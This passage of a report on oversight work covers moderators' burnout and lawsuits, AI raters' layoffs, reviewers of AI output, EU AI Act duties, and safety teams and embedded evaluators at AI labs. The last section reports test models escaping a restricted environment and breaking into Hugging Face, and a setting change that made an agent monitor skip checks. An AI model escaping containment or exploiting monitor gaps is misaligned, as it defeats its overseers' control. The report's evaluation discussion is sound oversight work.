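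Only 131 of the 311 moderators have results from the third survey. The published averages imply that the other 180 averaged about 19.4 for burnout on the second survey, compared with 17.7 for the 131 who completed the third. This would be expected if burned-out moderators were more likely to leave, but some of the 180 had joined too late or didn't answer, and the researchers couldn't tell how many.

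For the same reason, the missing 180 don't provide a turnover rate, and vendors don't appear to publish one. Spence and DeMarco's respondents had been in the job for 20.7 months on average, but that doesn't show how long moderators typically stay. A growing company hires many new people, so its average would be low even if nobody quit. Clients could get a turnover rate by requiring vendors to report departures by length of service.

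### Lawsuits over who is responsible

In May 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them PTSD and other conditions. The settlement covered about 11,250 people who had worked for vendors in four states. Each was to receive at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim more. An equal split would have come to about $4,600 a person before legal fees. Facebook admitted no wrongdoing, and the case never went to trial, so no court decided how much responsibility Facebook had for its vendors' workers.

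Spence and DeMarco mention legal risk as one reason companies may keep their research on employees' mental health private. Lawsuits may therefore win compensation for moderators while making it harder to find out how common the harm is.

Kenya's courts are considering the question that the American settlement left open. Daniel Motaung, a former Sama moderator, sued Meta and Sama in 2022, and a larger group sued in 2023 after Sama laid them off. The 187 moderators in the second case accuse the companies of forced labor, unlawful dismissal and damage to their mental health, among other things. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* reports that some of them told The Associated Press they were paid 60,000 shillings ($414) a month to watch horrific content for eight hours a day. An offer letter that Tighanimine and colleagues obtained from Sama gives the same monthly total.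 Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

In June 2023, at an early stage of the litigation, a judge called Facebook the moderators' "true employer", according to Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports them. Settlement talks collapsed that October. In December, DW reported that a judge had ruled that Meta's failure to pay the moderators was not contempt of court. The labor court had already rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no power over it, and in September 2024 Meta lost its appeal against that ruling.

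On April 22, 2026, the court ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama to face cross-examination (Capital Business, *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives*, 2026). The moderators dispute the director's sworn statement, including the claim that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them. The order is procedural and doesn't settle whether the work harmed them or who should pay. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing firms.

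If the moderators win, platforms will find it harder to deny responsibility for working conditions at their vendors. They might respond by improving those conditions, or by moving the work to a country where courts are less likely to hold them liable.

### Dismissals of AI raters

Google has long relied on GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi, to manage people who rate its search results. In 2023 a team of "super raters" began working on Google's AI products. The team included writers and teachers, many with advanced degrees, who edited, rewrote and tested the answers of products such as the chatbot Gemini. WIRED reported in 2025 that super raters employed directly by GlobalLogic earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those hired through other firms earned $18 to $22 for the same work.

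In August 2025 more than 200 of Google's contract raters lost their jobs without warning, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025). Google told WIRED that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, which were responsible for their employment and working conditions. *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* (Goreja, 2025) notes that some raters suspected they had been training their replacements.

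The dismissals followed months of conflict over pay. In February the Alphabet Workers Union had filed a complaint accusing GlobalLogic of illegally silencing workers. Levario, a task lead and union member, told Fortune (2025) that the company introduced a policy on "social spaces" after he circulated a union survey about pay and conditions. Two raters later complained to the National Labor Relations Board that they had been fired unfairly, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. These are allegations, and an employer can have other reasons for cutting a large team. But raters who saw organizers lose their jobs may have become less willing to speak up.

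Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 people from its data annotation team in September 2025, Reuters reported. Storyboard18 put the cut at about a third of the team. xAI told the workers by email on a Friday night that it no longer needed most of its "generalist AI tutors". They lost access to company systems immediately but were to be paid until their contracts ended or until November 30. The next day xAI said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as medicine and finance, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk’s Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* (2025).

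The email referred to the tutors' "employment with xAI", so working directly for an AI company doesn't guarantee a rater a secure job either. Specialists may not be much safer. *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reports that xAI had paused hiring them by June 2026, though this needs confirmation.

The move to specialists makes sense for the quality of oversight, because a rater with no medical training can judge whether a medical answer reads well but not whether it is right. But GlobalLogic's raters had qualifications and little job security, so companies can evidently recruit able people for this work without offering them a career.

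Contract workers have also tried to bargain collectively. In January 2026, staff at the Dublin offices of Covalen, whose services for Meta include AI training, went on strike for union recognition and better pay, leave and redundancy terms, according to SOMO, a research group that studies multinational companies. Short contracts weaken such efforts because a vendor can often get rid of an organizer by letting her contract expire.

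### What contracting does to the quality of review

When an experienced moderator leaves, the vendor loses her knowledge of cases that the written rules don't settle. *Trauma behind the algorithm* points out that moderators have to weigh nuance and cultural meaning. A phrase that looks harmless in a dictionary may be a threat in one region. High turnover plausibly leads to more mistakes. The inspector general's audit suggested that it does among airport screeners, but for moderators and raters this remains conjecture. A platform could test it when changing vendors by having independent experts audit samples of decisions from before and after the change, then comparing the results with those for a language whose vendor stayed the same.

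Accuracy targets can penalize the reviewers who know most. If nobody has established the right answer, a vendor may score reviewers by whether they agree with the majority. Suppose only one moderator in five recognizes a coded slur, and three moderators judge each post independently. A majority will recognize it only about 10% of the time (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³), and with five moderators that falls to 6%. In a group of three, a moderator who recognizes the slur will be outvoted 64% of the time (0.8²), and each time her accuracy score will fall.

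She may eventually learn to vote as she expects the others to. The arithmetic is sound, but it is again conjecture how often vendors score reviewers this way and how much it changes the reviewers' decisions. A simple safeguard would be to let reviewers mark a case as disputed and give a reason. Someone who knows the language or subject would then decide the case before it counted towards anyone's score.

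There is better evidence that contract workers struggle to report problems that don't fit the form in front of them. Tighanimine and colleagues cite earlier research that found data workers had little influence over platform policies, and Sama's secrecy terms made it risky to raise a problem elsewhere. In February 2026, Sama workers who labeled video from Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses complained publicly, through newspapers, that they were seeing users' private moments, including sex, which is the sort of fault an overseer should report.

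Meta ended its contract with Sama less than two months later, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Kimani (2026) reported that Sama announced 1,108 redundancies and said it had tried to persuade Meta to keep the work in Nairobi. The timing doesn't prove that Meta acted because of the complaints, but workers at other vendors could easily conclude that they might lose their jobs if they speak up.

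Nobody seems to have measured how many faults go unreported for this reason. A client could estimate the number by having an outside researcher survey its vendors' workers anonymously about the problems they had noticed in the past month. It could then check how many of those problems had reached its own staff.

### The case for contracting, and how to keep skilled people

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* explains that many platforms turned to outsourcing because they have to review enormous amounts of content at all hours. A vendor can gather speakers of many languages in one office. The moderators suing in Nairobi, for example, came from several African countries. A vendor can also cover night hours in one country with staff working daytime in another, which would spare people the rotating shifts that wore out drone crews. Vendors with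 several clients can move workers between projects when demand changes, though that didn't save the 1,108 jobs at Sama.

Short-lived demand is the strongest argument for hiring AI raters on contract. A company may need 300 people to grade a model's answers for six months and then need chemists instead. Permanent jobs for all 300 would be expensive, and xAI's layoffs suggest such a company might cut them anyway.

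Contracting doesn't have to mean low pay or low standing. Military contractors attracted experienced drone sensor operators by paying them far more than the Air Force did. Platforms could likewise use their buying power to raise moderators' pay. Doubling the pay of 100 moderators who earn $414 a month would cost about $500,000 a year.

Outside pressure can also improve a vendor's conditions, particularly when it comes from clients, according to *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025). But the improvements may not last. Tighanimine and colleagues report that Fairwork, which scores employers on labor standards, first found that Sama met none of its thresholds. Sama then made 24 policy changes and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but fell to 3 in the next evaluation. A client that cares about conditions should therefore write them into the vendor's contract and check them every year.

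The most useful terms would give workers a contract that lasts as long as the project, tell them their targets and scores, and describe any disturbing material before they accept the job. Clients should also pay for counselors who don't report to the vendor. Vendors may also want to screen applicants, though screening can't make up for a workload that would exhaust almost anyone. *Assessment of predictive validity of the Cognitive Adaptability and Resiliency Employment Screener* found that one questionnaire predicted moderators' later burnout and stress.

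Keeping the best people also requires jobs they can be promoted into. A platform could employ a small permanent team for each major language or subject, recruit it mainly from its vendors' most experienced moderators, and leave most of the queue to contract workers. The permanent team would settle disputed cases and take reports of faults directly from contract workers, whose secrecy agreements should expressly allow such reports. It would also preserve knowledge of difficult cases when the platform changes vendors.

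## People who review AI output at work

Platforms and AI companies hire moderators and raters specifically to review. Many other people have become reviewers in jobs they already held, because software now drafts the code, replies or decisions they used to produce themselves. Nobody seems to have counted them, and few have "reviewer" in their job title.

### New duties under old job titles

Software engineers are the clearest case. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The figure measures how often people were involved, not how many changes they checked or how carefully. An engineer who writes an instruction and accepts the result has steered the change, even if she didn't read the code closely. Engineers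 may also have checked some of the other 12% and found nothing to alter.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer support agents, some of whom received an AI tool that suggested replies during chats. Agents with the tool could send, edit or ignore its suggestions, so they now judged answers as well as writing them. They resolved about 15% more problems per hour. If managers raise targets to match a gain like that, agents will have no spare time to check the suggestions.

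In a 2024 ethics opinion, the American Bar Association told lawyers to verify AI output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require. It also said that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill for the time they spend reviewing an AI draft, which gives law firms less reason to rush the review.

Public offices have reviewed automated decisions since before the current generation of AI. In 2014 Poland's job centers began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the research group AlgorithmWatch. The group attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

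### Designing the reviewer's job

Two recent studies treat oversight as a job that an employer can design well or badly. Both use the SMART model from organizational psychology, which holds that good work is stimulating, allows mastery, gives people autonomy, connects them with others (the "relational" quality) and makes tolerable demands.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), twelve students and researchers with grading experience oversaw an AI system that marked student work. Six came from computer science and six from psychology, and they worked in groups of three. They had 20 minutes to check the marks on 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Afterwards they discussed the experience, and in another session they used paper to design a better screen for the task.

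In all four groups, people began by grading the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and many found it frustrating. One participant focused on answers with full marks and felt bad about lowering them. Another in the same group looked for students the AI might have failed by mistake, and had a better experience. Two groups left accept and reject buttons for individual answers out of their designs because these buttons drew them back into grading.

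In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five anonymous conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behavior, in addition to their teaching and grading. A researcher sat in on twelve weekly meetings, and the tutors attended two workshops and answered four questionnaires.

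In week nine the researchers changed the software to let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues and message students. Tutors began receiving comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' comments to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less.

Here is what the two studies found about each feature of the job:

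| Feature | Workshops (2025) | Tutors (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Easy answers were boring to recheck; unusual ones were more engaging | All eight found the work repetitive; filtering conversations helped |
| Meaning | Saving a student from an unfair fail felt worthwhile | Improving the assistant for future students felt worthwhile |
| Feedback | People wanted to see their progress and the effect of corrections | Tutors still doubted that their comments mattered |
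| Autonomy | People liked choosing what to check but were unsure of their responsibilities | Tutors had enough and seldom raised it |
| Contact with others | People wanted to swap odd answers with colleagues | Sharing created a sense of community, but seven of eight rated contact no higher afterwards |
| Workload | Checking every answer was too much | Manageable, but tutors questioned whether it was worth the effort |

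One tutor complained that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. An employer who adds oversight to an existing job should expect this reaction if people can't see how it helps them do what they took the job to do.

The tutors had reason to doubt their influence. Their comments changed the assistant only once, because the course's lecturer had wanted to check the quality of the comments before letting them affect students. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that a better interface can't fix this. The people running the system have to act on reviewers' comments and tell the reviewers what changed.

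A better screen also could not settle what the tutors were supposed to want from the assistant. One tutor noticed that he had criticized a behavior in one conversation and its opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that such contradictions arise because nobody has decided how the assistant should behave, and that the teaching staff or the provider must decide. Until they do, it is impossible to measure how many errors a reviewer misses, because there is no definition of an error.

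Oversight that reviewers enjoy isn't necessarily effective. Some workshop participants proposed checking whichever answers were easiest or most fun. The tutors' filter raises the same problem, because the dull conversations they skipped may have contained the most serious errors. Coverage was also thin. If each of the assistant's 2,493 recorded interactions was a separate conversation, and no two tutors read the same one, the minimum quota covered about 19% of them over twelve weeks (8 × 5 × 12 = 480). A sensible compromise would be to assign each reviewer a random sample and let her choose the rest.

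The workshops were brief, and nobody's grade depended on them. The tutors' study lasted longer, but it had no comparison group, and the tutors used the new software for only about three weeks. The changes came together, just before the busy end of term, so their effects are hard to separate. Neither study measured how many errors people caught. The link between job quality and good oversight is therefore plausible but unproven. An employer could test it by giving half its reviewers regular reports on what their corrections had changed, then comparing how many planted errors each half found.

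### When people make good work worse

Another problem, raised by a randomized trial at Yale, is that people can spoil output that was already good. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online platform. Each completed tasks from their own profession, either without AI or with one of 13 models, which ranged from Llama-2 to GPT-5 according to Merali's summary, *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*. A task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, plus a $15 bonus if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

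For the analytical and writing tasks, Merali also had the graders score answers that the models had produced by themselves:

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3–3.7 |
| People with weaker models | about 4.3 |
| Strongest models alone | 5.0–6.0 |
| People with the strongest models | about 4.3 |

Models trained with ten times as much computation scored 0.51 points higher on their own, but people who used them did no better than people who used weaker models. People using the weaker models produced better work than they or the model did alone, but those using the strongest models would have done better by submitting the model's answer unchanged. Each year of progress in the models still cut the time per task by about 8%.

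Participants used the model as an assistant and wrote their own submissions, so the experiment wasn't a trial of human review. They weren't asked to approve a finished answer, and the answers that Merali graded separately weren't necessarily the ones they saw. Merali says the experiment wasn't designed to explain the result and that the cause is unknown. People may have rewritten good answers to avoid appearing to have copied them. The lowest grades, which brought no payment, typically went to work that ignored instructions or showed signs of bot use.

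The finding that quality stayed flat is also uncertain. Readers of the summary complained that the chart had no error bars. One said the conclusion seemed to depend on two outlying models. Another fitted a line by eye that rose by about 0.3 points, while Merali's was almost level. Merali replied that the published estimate gives more weight to models with more participants and adjusts for the difficulty of the tasks. If the steeper line were right, people would have kept more than half of the models' improvement.

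A registry entry also called *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which appears to be for the same trial, lists solicitors and software engineers among the planned participants. The published results don't cover either group, though both now review a good deal of AI output.

An earlier trial, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), suggests that people don't always cancel out a better model's advantage. It gave 1,800 tasks to 300 professional translators, whose grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in the computation used to train the model they used. Translators may recognize a good translation more easily than consultants recognize a good business report, but the trials also differed in other ways.

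For reviewers, the lesson is that knowing when to leave something alone becomes more important as AI improves. Suppose correcting a faulty output does as much good as spoiling a sound one does harm. A reviewer then improves the results only if:

share of sound outputs she spoils < (share of outputs that are faulty × share of faults she fixes) / share of outputs that are sound

If 20% of an AI system's outputs are faulty and a reviewer fixes 60% of those, she can spoil up to 15% of the sound ones before she does more harm than good. If only 2% are faulty, the limit falls to 1.2%. A reviewer whose changes were useful with last year's model could therefore do harm with a more accurate one this year, even though her skill hasn't changed.

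Employers can reduce the damage by asking reviewers to name a specific fault before they change anything. They should also have independent experts grade a sample of work from before and after review, without telling them which version is which. A reviewer who never changes anything isn't ideal either, because they may be trusting the AI too much (automation bias). The best reviewers know the subject well enough to spot errors and to recognize when the AI's answer is better than their own.

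### Whether reviewers keep the ability to judge

People develop that kind of skill by doing the work, so Bainbridge's warning that operators lose skills they don't use applies to reviewers too. Gaube and colleagues call this a central dilemma of AI oversight.

The best-known field evidence comes from colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share of these procedures in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648).

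A drop of six percentage points matters to patients, but loss of skill may not be the whole explanation. The study compared two periods instead of randomly choosing which doctors would be exposed to AI, so other changes could have affected the result. The number of procedures at the centers, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and hurried doctors may miss more. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for the software to point things out, a habit that might be easier to reverse.

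Gradual losses of skill and autonomy may be harder to notice. Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2023) described an accounting firm whose staff had relied on software to manage records of fixed assets. When the firm stopped using the software, it discovered that the staff could no longer do the work properly. Faas and colleagues cite a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology and interviews with developers who oversee software agents. Both mainly reported that people's mastery and autonomy had declined.

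The customer-service study found the reverse. During outages of the AI tool, agents who had used it still worked faster than before they received it, and the improvement was larger among those who had followed its suggestions more closely. The agents seem to have learned from the tool's examples.

These findings are compatible if the effect on skill depends on which parts of the work people still practice. The support agents still talked to customers all day, and they saw good answers as they did. The colonoscopy software took over some of the searching, which is the skill the researchers measured. Someone who only approves finished work practices even less than those doctors did. This explanation is a guess, since the occupations and tools differed in many other ways.

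Several of the statistics tutors enjoyed learning how the assistant answered questions, and for some this was one of the task's few rewards. But Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn their standards from an AI system may become less able to judge it independently. For instance, an accountant trained mainly on an AI's reports could come to see its usual omissions as normal practice.

Employers should measure how well people work without AI before introducing it, because afterwards it's too late to get a clean baseline. Each month, they can have people handle a small random sample of suitable cases without AI and check whether performance has fallen. These cases also give people practice. If an hour of practice a week isn't enough to prevent a decline, the employer can increase it.

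### Where future reviewers will come from

Senior reviewers usually learned to judge work by first doing it as juniors. If AI takes over the junior work, an employer may save money for years before it notices that nobody is ready to replace its senior reviewers.

The evidence on whether this is happening is mixed. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to other workers. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring at technology companies could explain part of the fall. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours in exposed occupations in Denmark. Neither study can show what more capable AI has done since, and neither measured how many people are able to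 review its work.

The number of juniors an employer needs depends on how many senior reviewers leave and how many juniors last long enough to replace them:

juniors hired per year = senior reviewers leaving per year / share of juniors who stay until they are qualified

Suppose a company has 50 senior reviewers and five leave each year. If it takes seven years to become a senior reviewer and 85% of juniors stay each year, about 32% of each year's hires will get there (0.85⁷ ≈ 0.32). The company therefore has to hire about 16 juniors a year to replace the five who leave. If it cuts hiring to eight, it will eventually gain only two or three senior reviewers a year while still losing five. The shortage won't appear until seven years after the cut, because people hired earlier will keep qualifying. By then, hiring more juniors would take another seven years to help.

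The company could instead hire experienced people from competitors, but this fails if those competitors have all cut junior hiring too. It could also hope that AI will soon need less human review. That may happen, but if it doesn't, the company will have few quick ways to get experienced reviewers.

A cheaper option is to train juniors faster. They could work through old cases without AI and then compare their answers with the known outcomes, which would give them far more feedback than ordinary work does. Senior staff would still have to supervise them, and given the shortage of instructors at Holloman, an employer shouldn't assume those staff have time to spare. Juniors should also do some real work unaided, even when AI could do it more cheaply, and the employer should count the extra cost as training.

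### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output and override or stop it. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use such systems, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend its use if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk.

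These duties don't yet apply because the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, shortly before most were due to begin. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone ones. These rules usually won't cover an engineer who reviews AI-written code or an agent who edits suggested replies.

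The amendment left the wording on overseers unchanged, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms, but weakened a broader duty to train staff. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help them develop that knowledge. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty was a burden, particularly for smaller companies. People who oversee high-risk systems will still be entitled to the necessary training once Article 26 applies.

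The EU AI Act has few rules on staffing levels. Article 14 sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Article 26 otherwise leaves deployers free to organize their own resources. An employer could appoint one well-trained person with full authority to oversee the AI screening of 10,000 job applications a month. A regulator might argue that this person lacked "necessary support" or could not oversee the system effectively, but neither article specifies how much time oversight requires.

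The 2026 framework by Gaube and colleagues would make such gaps easier to see. It describes overseers by their competence, authority, responsibility and intentions, and includes a form for organizations to record these and any limits on time and other resources. When the researchers tried the form on a hiring system with two overseers, they saw a risk that each would leave the problem to the other. Article 14's requirement for separate checks reduces that risk in biometric identification, though two rushed people can still make the same mistake.

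Neither the law nor the framework's form covers careers. An employer can comply with Article 26 by adding oversight to a junior employee's duties without raising her pay, reducing her other work or offering any prospect of promotion. She may have the authority to stop the system but still need a good appraisal from the manager who bought it. Employers who use the form could also record how many paid hours are set aside for review, who appraises the overseer and which jobs the experience would qualify her for.

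## Safety staff and outside evaluators inside AI labs

Safety staff at the companies that build the most capable AI models may also have to challenge the people who decide their careers, and their objections can delay a product that the company depends on for its income.

These companies, known as frontier labs, employ evaluators. They also employ safety researchers, who study how to make models behave as their developers intend. Other staff review behavior that automated monitors flag, including the actions of AI agents doing the companies' own research.

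### What the labs disclose

None of the labs appears to publish how many people do each of these jobs, how long they stay or how many reach senior management. Job advertisements sometimes state the pay. In December 2025 OpenAI offered $555,000 a year plus shares for a head of preparedness, who would lead its work on catastrophic risks. But the salary for one senior post doesn't indicate what the people who read flagged transcripts earn, or whether some of them are contract workers like the AI raters.

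Most of these staff rank well below the people with formal power to delay a release. In September 2024 OpenAI gave that power to its Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members. Researchers can recommend a delay, but the labs don't publish how often their staff have done so or what happened next. That information would be more useful than a headcount, though a year without delays could simply mean that the models were safe.

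*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that outsiders examine how a lab handled past flags, including how many were false alarms and whether someone reviewed them quickly enough to prevent harm. Late reviews would suggest that the lab had too few reviewers, even if it did not disclose how many it had.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," according to The Next Web. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, which safety researchers need to test large models.

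Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI also dropped contract terms that could have cost departing employees their shares if they criticized it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, estimated in August of that year that the number of people there working on the safety of highly advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. OpenAI didn't publish its own count.

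Miles Brundage, who led the team preparing for such systems, resigned in October. According to Fortune (2024), he said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish and that people often dismiss warnings from inside the industry as hype. The second complaint is about prestige. Brundage was a respected researcher, but he thought outsiders took him less seriously because of his employer.

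OpenAI had also fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said his memo about weak security contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that it did.

Several of those who left OpenAI kept working on AI safety elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work. Their departures weakened OpenAI's oversight, but because they stayed in the field, one lab's attrition rate would overstate the loss to AI safety as a whole.

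These researchers had well-paid jobs that many people admired. They complained mainly about resources and influence, and low prestige in the ordinary sense doesn't explain those complaints. But people who resign with a public statement are unlikely to be typical, and we know much less about why their colleagues stayed.

### Four teams in 27 months

OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams in 27 months, including Superalignment. It dissolved Brundage's team when he left, and in February 2026 it disbanded the Mission Alignment team after 16 months. In August it dissolved the Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, is also leaving.

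Moving safety staff into other groups isn't necessarily a demotion. A researcher who works beside the people training a model may hear about problems sooner and get changes made more easily. But she may also report to someone whose success depends on releasing that model. OpenAI could show which effect is stronger by publishing how often safety staff changed or delayed a launch before and after each reorganization.

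The reorganizations are harder to defend as a way to build careers, because a safety researcher at OpenAI who hoped to lead her team one day couldn't count on the team lasting that long. The Air Force's drone pilots at least had a permanent field in which to seek promotion.

### Outside evaluators move in

The biggest change since 2024 is that labs have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. Before that, they mostly tested nearly finished models over the internet. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model couldn't have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

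In a small trial in March, one employee of METR, a nonprofit funded by donations, had already spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking some of the systems it uses to monitor its own AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting made Anthropic's system mislabel an agent's activity, so the monitor never checked it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

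After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They still couldn't question the model involved, and they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing, employee-like access to a team of outside evaluators, and Altman promised employee-level access at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. OpenAI named four assessors in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms differ considerably:

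| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, with ongoing access promised | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; number of people not announced |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models and selected tests and records |
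| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings | Two public reports | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other nonpublic information |

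METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this resembles contract work. He welcomes the program and the choice of evaluators but says the program falls short of Altman's promise.

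Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him on this, describing the access as "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee beforehand and can refuse requests for more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, but haven't settled the details.

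### What the evaluators can tell the public

Under one of OpenAI's rules, Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings. But it also makes employees' warnings harder to use, and Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site evaluators things that they haven't told management.

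The ban on publishing Transluce's results for internal-only models is more worrying. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, and access to such models is one of the main reasons to place evaluators inside a lab. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full report, so directors could still act on it, but the public won't know whether the evaluators found any problems that needed action.

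METR has already produced a substantial report under Anthropic's more generous terms. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks assessing how fast Anthropic was improving its models. They held about 15 interviews, examined internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models.

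Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers can't check it, and they have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they can't see. METR did say how much Anthropic had removed. It also concluded in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the arrangement hasn't stopped it from publishing unwelcome findings.

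METR's dependence on the labs is still a concern, because an evaluator that publishes harsh findings may not be invited back. For its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR let the participating companies approve which nonpublic information it disclosed. It acknowledged that its reliance on good relations with them had affected redactions and how it handled unflattering claims.

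Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every three months, with redactions only for sensitive information. They also want the lab to name a senior employee who must respond to the findings, and to publish which recommendations it will adopt. The last point matters most for the evaluators' influence, because a lab could give them the access it promised and still make the assessment a formality by ignoring their advice.

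### The comparison with bank examiners

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's role with that of resident bank examiners. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, keeps examiners continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Like METR's team, these examiners work inside the institution and see confidential records.

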